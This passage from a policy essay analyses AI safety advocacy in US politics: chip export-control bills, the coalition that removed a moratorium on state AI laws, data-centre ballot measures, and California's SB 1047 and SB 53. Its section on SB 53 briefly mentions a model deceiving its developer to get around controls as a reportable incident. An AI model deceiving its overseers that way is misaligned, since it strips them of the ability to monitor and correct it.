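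Both arguments support controls, but the security argument alone gets safety advocates little of what they want. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as Mast first introduced it, officials licensing a chip sale to China would first have to certify that the chips would not help China's military or security services, that American buyers would still have enough, and that the United States would keep its lead in total computing power. The bill contained no test for catastrophic risk from AI and no limit on American companies, and it would have made exports to allies easier.

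The controls have plenty of support that doesn't depend on the safety argument. The bill's backers include American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, and FDD Action, a national security lobby group, and neither based its endorsement on the dangers of AI itself. So the controls pass the test, at least for people who accept the security case.

Many people in the government disagreed. The White House and its AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that China would develop its own chips more slowly if its companies depended on American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets having voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip controls to have the same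 effect. He points out that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That is weak evidence that controls backfire, because China had reasons to build up its own chip industry anyway. If he is right, though, the controls would also fail on safety grounds, because an agreement that relied on withholding chips could not constrain a China that made its own.

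### From the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill

In 2025 the main proposal was the GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before getting a licence to sell them to China. Safety groups supported it in the government's own terms. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety research group, called it essentially "America First, for AI", as quoted in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use for research and growth.

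This argument depended on a chip shortage, and people disagreed about whether there was one. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said Nvidia had many more willing buyers than chips. Nvidia denied that its sales to China left fewer chips for American customers, and one analyst thought the long waits were normal for such orders. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would also restrict older chips that posed no threat to national security. Without a shortage, the bill would have done little for American buyers. Supporters who mainly wanted to limit China's computing power would have done better to say so.

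The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress dropped the act from the final bill after the White House objected, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers.

That decision annoyed enough Republicans to prompt a new round of bills. Mast's committee approved the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026 over the objections of Sacks and prominent Trump supporters. In March it approved the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure, by 42 votes to none (Representative Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). By July senators were preparing to add both bills to their version of the defence bill, along with the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment (Chow, 2026, *Beijing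 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The bills then gained much more momentum. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly helped, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

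The leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Even the White House, without endorsing the AI Overwatch Act, added provisions to it on China's use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On the day of Huang's hearing, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed to include all three bills. This comes from unnamed people who spoke to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, who describes the planned measures as follows:

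- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and would try to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor stocks of them.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools, then impose controls on foreign companies. These companies would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China.

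In early December the final text was still unpublished, and Congress had not passed the package. Eastland wrote that the main ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues had described the version in a November draft as permanent. The package looked likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would probably have to sign it because he wanted the military spending.

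Safety advocates can't claim much of the credit. Their groups endorsed the bills and lobbied for them, but security hawks wrote them, and a spy scandal and an election that handed Congress to the Democrats did more than the lobbying to advance them. The episode shows that a measure can get far when powerful people want it for their own reasons, but relying on those people is risky because they also decide what the measure contains. The Match Act, for example, would reach well beyond AI. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* warns that it would squeeze the supply of ordinary chips for cars and consumer electronics.

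### Does a new label help?

Leicht thinks lawmakers will soon notice if advocates change their language but not their demands. He imagines a well-known AI safety advocate who returns to Congress as head of "AI security" and again asks for limits on releasing powerful models openly. Someone will ask how security differs from safety, and he thinks the advocate can't reply that "security sounds great to Republicans." In his view, a new name helps only if it reflects a new agenda, so he asks which of their 2023 demands advocates would give up. In early 2025, he noted that adding tough export controls to the old list had not rid AI safety of its political baggage.

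The fight over the GAIN AI Act gives him some support. Its sponsor was a Trump ally and the case for it was about American customers, but Nvidia still linked it to AI safety. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025) quotes a company statement saying that an earlier Biden export rule had rested on "doomer science fiction" and should not be revived. Nobody can say how much this hurt the bill, which dozens of lobbyists and the White House also opposed.

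One reply is that a measure which passes the test isn't an old demand with a new label. Mast wanted chip controls whether or not anyone feared superintelligence, so for him they weren't a safety demand in disguise. Another reply is that the British and American governments kept paying for work that safety advocates wanted, because it was useful for national security, even after their AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The American institute went on testing unreleased models, and the prime minister read a letter from the British one before he gave his warning about a tipping point.

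This is only a partial answer to Leicht. The American institute had a small budget, and its evaluations didn't oblige developers to do anything. More importantly, governments chose the new names themselves. Unlike an official body that tests models for a security ministry, a campaign group has to explain which side it took in the fight over a California safety bill.

### Does security language feed the race?

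A more serious objection from some safety researchers is that arguing for chip controls as a way to beat China may win the controls but worsen the competition between countries. They think this competition is one of the main reasons AI is dangerous, because each side cuts corners to stay ahead. When Mast's committee approved the Chip Security Act, he said it was about "winning the AI Arms Race", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

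In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries should not rush to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) before their rivals do. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and think cooperation would bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly describes the race as accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits".

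The objection matters because the White House's order against state AI laws already uses the race as an argument against safety rules at home. Advocates who help convince Congress that the race is decisive will face the same argument when they ask for limits on American developers. Those developers have their own reasons to encourage that argument. OpenAI reportedly supports the chip restrictions. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns against letting such companies form a "safety cartel".

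Security language could also make cooperation with China harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international AI safety forums as an early step. China's embassy in Washington has already condemned the chip bills, and further controls may make the Chinese government less willing to take part.

Supporters of the controls can answer that politicians like Mast would talk about an arms race whatever safety advocates said, and that if advocates stayed out of the debate, nobody would ask for provisions that help with safety. Controls might even slow the race if they left China too far behind to compete closely. But that depends on American developers using the extra time for caution, which none of the three bills requires.

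Advocates can also avoid much of the problem by choosing measures that serve national security without requiring anyone to beat China, such as vaccines, model testing and plans for power grid failures. For chip controls, where the rivalry is harder to avoid, the best approach may be to ask for safety rules at the same time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, tried this with senators in February 2026. He asked lawmakers that winter for both chip controls and a law on AI transparency. After meeting him, the Republican senator Thom Tillis told Axios he agreed that Congress shouldn't override state AI laws without replacing them. Few advocates could get that meeting, and Amodei's company stands to gain from keeping chips away from its Chinese competitors.

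## Coalitions with groups that want AI regulated for other reasons

Safety advocates can also look for allies outside the government. Many groups want AI regulated for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and some have far more members or better political contacts than any AI safety group.

### What allies have to agree on

The best-known academic account of such alliances is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, sorts political beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty and equality, or how much to leave to markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom change them. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole field, such as water policy, and cover how serious its problems are, what causes them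 and what the government should do. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme, and are the easiest to change.

*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes a coalition as a group whose members share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions to a significant extent. Their deep beliefs can differ. For example, a conservative who usually trusts markets may accept that they don't prevent water pollution, and can then work with environmentalists on a pollution law.

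Allies who agree on a proposal may still disagree about the problem behind it. Sabatier describes a dispute in California in which recreational and commercial fishers both opposed protected marine areas. The two groups disagreed about what caused the problem, though, and formed separate camps within the alliance.

A common enemy also holds allies together. People tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they probably are, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift". This exaggeration draws allies closer but makes it harder to compromise with the other side.

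The framework predicts that allies and opponents in a major dispute will stay much the same for a decade, although the evidence for this is mixed. It may be a poor guide to AI, which is a new field. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) point out that people in a new field probably haven't settled what they believe, and that researchers know little about how these people choose their allies.

### The possible partners

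*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six groups. The Tech Right, which venture capitalists and OpenAI's president help fund, expects AI to bring abundance and wants one federal law to override state laws. The AI Safety faction fears catastrophe and wants binding rules on frontier developers. AI Populists, backed by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust the big technology companies. The AI Ethics faction has influence but spends nothing on elections. Pragmatists work on the wording of bills.

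Safety advocates have sided with both kinds of populist. This is awkward because AI Populists want voters to punish any candidate who takes the AI industry's money, and much of the safety faction's election money comes from the AI developer Anthropic.

Possible partners also include groups that don't focus mainly on AI. The last column below gives a concession that might satisfy each group without reducing catastrophic risk. These are inferences from the groups' demands.

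| Partner | What it wants | What it brings | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Rules on chatbots and other products children use | Bereaved parents whose testimony politicians find hard to dismiss | A child-safety law |
| Unions | Protection of jobs | Members who lobby and vote | Retraining or job guarantees |
| State officials | Freedom to make and enforce their own laws | Legal authority, and access to senators of their own party | A federal law that spares the laws they care about |
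| Churches | Respect for humanity's special place, and protection of families | Congregations and moral standing | Unclear, since some object to superintelligence itself |
| The populist right | Less power for big technology companies | Large audiences and access to Trump | Rules against political bias |
| Opponents of data centres | Lower bills, less pollution and a local say | Voters in both parties | Building the data centre somewhere else |

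Opponents can break up a coalition by giving one member what it wants. In the summer of 2025 they nearly did.

### How the Senate voted 99 to 1

That May, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban had attracted little notice. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she would have voted against it if she had known about the ban. By then, 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations, according to a Stanford count cited by CalMatters (2025).

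Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta made the ban their top priority and that Trump's technology advisers supported it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Other supporters said a patchwork of state laws would help China.

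In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a condition for federal broadband money. The Senate's rules adviser allowed this version in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes, so opponents had to win over several Republican senators.

State officials were well placed to do that. Legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states already had good AI laws, and some worried about losing the broadband money. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years. She feared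 the ban would undo the law.

Other opponents of the ban had different fears. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot's maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that it would let companies sell dangerous products with no accountability. Many conservatives believed that social media companies had stifled their speech during the COVID-19 pandemic and didn't want to exempt the industry from regulation. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also objected. So did the hard-right Republicans of the House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups that the campaign group Demand Progress had organised, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

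Over the last weekend of June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the ban's Republican critics. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that the deal would shorten the ban from ten years to five. It would also exempt child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. But the exemptions would not cover a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and laws written to restrict AI usually put some burden on them. The deal protected Blackburn's two main causes, at least on paper, but not state laws on catastrophic risk.

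It lasted about a day. At eight on Monday morning, the conservative activist Mike Davis called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who hosts a popular right-wing show (Nguyen, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*). Davis went on the show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolies. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, he told the Associated Press (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office.

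That night Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying there were problems with its wording, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate voted to remove it after four in the morning on 1 July. Cruz voted against his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it.

Cruz said his deal would have passed easily if Blackburn had stuck to it. He blamed its failure on China, California's Democratic governor and "radical left-wing groups", among others. Brown and O'Brien point out that he didn't mention the many Republican officials who had opposed him, which makes his speech a fair example of the devil shift.

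The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, calling it "a really close win". Chilson says Republican leaders knew they had lost and planned a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the vote on the main bill. If so, far fewer than 99 senators actually opposed the ban, and Blackburn's change of mind may have decided the outcome.

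### What the AI safety groups did

Safety groups did some of the organising. Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other groups collected more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. When Cruz and Blackburn published their deal, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, helped lead an appeal to the Senate from more than 130 organisations. Anti-trafficking charities, composers and the Future of Life Institute signed it. The appeal was about children, consumers and artists, and didn't mention catastrophe.

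Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophic risk, noticed that opponents of the ban almost never raised that risk in public, though he presumes it influenced some of them privately. He thinks all the opposition that mattered came from Republicans. The timing supports him, because the deal was still alive on Monday morning, before Davis and Bannon attacked it. But by then the petitions, the governors' letter and weeks of lobbying had made Republican senators nervous, and nobody knows whether the ban would have failed without that pressure.

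### The second attempt

Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, tried again that autumn to pass the ban, by putting it in the annual defence bill. Trump publicly told Congress to pass it there or in a separate bill. Republicans in Congress persuaded him to hold back an executive order on the subject while they looked for a bill to attach the ban to (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

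The earlier opponents of the ban campaigned against it again. Over 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, as did faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*. In December Republicans dropped the ban. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits an alliance, from Bannon to Bernie Sanders, that agreed on one point, that Congress should not override state AI laws without replacing them with a strong federal law.

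Days later Trump signed his order against those laws. The coalition could persuade legislators to withhold their votes, but the order didn't require a vote. It called for a federal bill that, like the Cruz–Blackburn deal, would spare child-safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk.

### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

People who want to stop a bill need to agree only that it is bad, but to pass one they have to agree on a text. The groups that defeated the ban would have struggled to do that. Paxton wanted Texas to keep regulating lightly and favoured a limited federal law. Sanders came to support a pause on AI. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution but said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down.

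Legislative procedure also makes it easier to block a bill than to pass one. The campaign against the moratorium had to turn a few Republicans against one provision, while an ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Even lawmakers who might like a bill can have partisan reasons to block it. Hashim reports in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory on AI before the 2026 elections.

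Mowshowitz adds that opposing a bad bill and passing a good one call for different arguments. Opponents can honestly list every objection, including some that matter little to them. Sponsors, he thinks, should say why they really want the bill and then offer other groups reasons to join. A commenter on his article drew nearly the opposite lesson. The campaign had won with other people's arguments, so perhaps safety advocates should fill their bills with things other groups want. That might get more votes, but each addition could also create new opponents, and sponsors may end up trading away the part that deals with catastrophe to get the bill passed.

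The strategy is better suited to dealing with a hostile government than it first appears, because keeping the states free to legislate is valuable while Congress and the president are trying to override safety laws.

### Conservatives and churches

The Alliance for Secure AI tries to win Republican support that will last longer than one vote. Brendan Steinhauser, its chief executive, helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and later helped elect Cruz to the Senate. His wife, Randan Steinhauser, leads the group's Faith Coalition. Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, interviewed them shortly before the 2026 elections. They described their lobbying, publicity and grassroots organising, and said their biggest problem was finding enough staff to put all their volunteers to work.

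Advocates begin with what their listeners already believe. Many Christians hold that God made humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth. Randan Steinhauser argues that people who believe this have a moral duty to resist a technology that could take that place. In Sabatier's terms, she uses a deep belief to support a policy rather than trying to change the belief.

Religious objections to AI differ. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things anyone could do. Proof that superintelligence was safe, which might satisfy a safety researcher, wouldn't satisfy him. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed the ministers' letter, has a more immediate worry, that students and preachers will let AI do their thinking. A rule against AI-written sermons would do more to address that than licensing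 frontier developers.

The results are hard to judge. Brendan Steinhauser points to two prominent Republicans who favour AI safeguards, Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, but their support doesn't show that the Alliance changed anyone's mind. Shapira doubted that the movement could grow quickly enough. Some conservatives are suspicious of the effort. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode and another safety group had hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska within days of each other. A spokesman replied that the public supported AI safeguards in every state where his group worked, and that politicians often approached the group first.

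Some allies have gone further and endorsed a safety demand. In October 2025 Bannon, the Duchess of Sussex and an adviser to the Pope on AI joined a public call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, endorsed it too. The signatories agreed on the policy that many safety advocates care about most, whereas the opponents of the moratorium never did. But signing takes little effort, and Beyer's comment asked developers and policymakers to "consider the potential danger" of superintelligence, a much milder request than a ban.

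### When an ally's goal takes over

Allies can also get what they want without reducing the danger that worries safety advocates. The clearest example is the campaign against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI.

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces opposition to data centers back to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Opponents elsewhere complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and resent having no say. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August 2026, candidates in both parties were backing away from projects their own leaders had courted.

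On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures affecting data centers. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported that 40 of 41 went against the industry. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, reported 44 of 45. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of 46 of 47 from Ballotpedia, an election reference site. The totals probably differ because the trackers included different measures and counted on different days. The industry's one win was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

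The measures were less drastic than the score suggests. Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres within its limits and removed three city commissioners who had approved one, but several other measures affect only projects that use more than 25 megawatts of power, or last only 180 days. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that 21 of the restrictions were in Ohio.

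Towns that hold a vote on data centres may also be more hostile to them than the average town. A statewide Ohio poll found that 55 per cent of adults opposed having one in their community, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Where developers had plans for particular sites, the vote against data centres was nearly 77 per cent in Upper Sandusky and about 80 per cent in Wilmington.

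These votes are weak evidence of how people view AI itself. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the Upper Sandusky campaign, said she doesn't oppose AI or development in general (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). In a national exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result can't show how many voters were thinking of their electricity bills.

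In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety argues that limits on data centres won't prevent a catastrophe. A company that can't build in one state will build in another, and a national ban would push construction abroad. Developers can also improve their models without more computing power by finding more efficient methods. And AI may become dangerous before a shortage of data centres slows it down. The center concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on how companies develop AI.

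Events so far mostly support this. More than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. The industry expects to add 38 gigawatts by 2027, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

The industry can also settle with these opponents cheaply. Trump had already pressed technology companies to pay for their own electricity, and after the election an industry group promised to invest in local communities and avoid straining their power and water supplies. If the industry kept those promises, many residents would have what they wanted and the companies could go on training the same models. Safety advocates who had put their time and reputation into the campaign would have made no progress on catastrophic risk.

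Supporters of the data-centre campaigns reply that the limits will slow AI somewhat by making it more expensive. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) quotes Politico's judgement that the votes probably won't stop construction but could raise its cost. Higher costs could matter for safety if the limits spread widely enough, because more computing power is one of the main ways to make models more capable. But National Law Review expects scarcity to make data centres that already have permits and power more valuable, which would help companies that built early.

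The other reply is that the campaigns build political power that advocates can use later. The Steinhausers take this view and regard data-centre protests as a step towards regulating superintelligence. There is some evidence that the campaigns are building political power. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). After the votes, Hawley came out for a national moratorium on data centres, so the issue moved quickly from town councils to Congress.

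A moratorium on new AI data centres could help safety advocates win AI rules, depending on what lawmakers ask for in return for lifting it. Under a bill that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supports, large new AI data centres would have to wait until federal AI rules existed, according to the *AI index* on electionodds.live, a site that follows candidates' odds on prediction markets. That would give companies a reason to accept such rules, although safety advocates would gain only if the rules covered catastrophic risk. Companies would not have that reason if the moratorium ended once they paid for their own electricity.

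## Small legal gains in the states

Three states passed safety laws for frontier AI developers while Congress argued over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. AI safety advocates helped shape these laws. They succeeded by taking their case to a level of government that was more willing to act, which political scientists call venue shopping, and by asking for much less after an early defeat.

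Advocates turn to the states partly because a state bill avoids the hurdles in Congress. A large state also has influence beyond its borders, because a company that offers the same model across the country will probably follow that state's rules everywhere instead of running a separate version. California has additional influence because so much of the industry is there. The main weakness of this route is that federal law can preempt state law, so advocates who choose it have to keep fighting preemption in Washington.

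### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if they had published everything they knew about it.

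Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he accepted much of the advocates' case. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing and the law rested on evidence.

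Newsom recruited AI experts to advise the state the same day he vetoed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener's allies saw the veto as a setback but kept going. In a press release from Wiener's office, California Senate District 11, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, said the campaign was "just getting started".

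### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the version of SB 1047 he vetoed with the final text of the new law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million; anyone who spends over $10 million substantially retraining one; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
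| Safety plan | Written before training begins, and good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care | Published plan that describes the company's approach to ten subjects; the company must follow it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an independent auditor | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | None |
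| Liability | Attorney General can sue for damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Protects employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents |
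| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations | Up to $1 million for each violation |
| Regulator | A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 1047 and SB 53 call for similar safety plans, but under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have argued in court that a company's precautions were inadequate. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they handle matters such as danger thresholds, cyber security and the risks of using their own models internally, but sets no minimum standard for how they do so. A company that writes a weak plan and follows it has complied. It can also weaken the plan later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

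The laws also define a reportable incident differently, which may matter more than the longer deadline. SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that raised the risk of critical harm even if nobody was hurt, including the theft of a model or a serious failure of the controls on it. SB 53 mostly covers only incidents that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. Its one real exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows catastrophe has become more likely. Under SB 53, if thieves copied a frontier model but had not yet used it, the developer would normally not have to report the theft.

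The penalties fell sharply too. If the computing power behind a model cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million. The $1 million maximum in SB 53 is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. But SB 1047's penalties based on computing cost would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. California can use SB 53 against a company that misses a reporting deadline or misleads the public, even if no harm follows.

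SB 53 also added requirements that developers publish a report with each new frontier model and that large developers regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But the law moved from controlling what companies do to making them disclose it.

### Who changed position

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models, but SB 53 ignores them as well, and its revenue threshold makes it narrower. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller developers may need another law later. But SB 53 required less than SB 1047. Newsom also had better political cover, because SB 53 cites the report his experts had written, so he could present the law as the evidence-based approach he had asked for. Congress had still not acted, which removed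 another reason to wait.

The largest developers also became more supportive of state regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Anthropic gave only qualified support to the final version of SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53. By 2026 both companies were supporting a stricter bill in Illinois (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

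The new laws required little change from these companies. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly made existing practice compulsory and extended it to less careful competitors. Companies also wanted state laws to match. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that she still thought the federal government was best placed to lead, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel".

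The advocates made the largest concession, giving up audits, the shutdown requirement and liability to get SB 53 passed. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists its sponsors as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action had also co-sponsored SB 1047. The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

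### The subpoenas

Campaigning for a modest bill could still be unpleasant. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on several non-profits that had criticised it. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI demanded, among other things, his private messages with California legislators. He accused the company of using its court case with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, and said Musk did not fund Encode.

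OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account. Musk was suing to stop the company's restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. Kwon said the brief raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether Musk's allies were coordinating their attacks, and that subpoenas were a normal way to get answers. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only asked for the bill to fit with other rules.

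Encode's brief explains why OpenAI's lawyers were interested in the group's funding. Their demand for messages to state legislators is harder to explain, unless they suspected that Musk was behind the bill too. Neither side's account settles what OpenAI intended. A small non-profit has much more trouble finding the lawyers and time to answer such a demand than a company of OpenAI's size does. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but they may make other small groups more cautious about opposing a company that is involved in a lawsuit.

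### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out much closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. One of its sponsors was Alex Bores, an assembly member who later ran for Congress.

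Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, the same month Trump issued his order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law, which she signed in March 2026, follows SB 53 closely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the changes a substantial overhaul.

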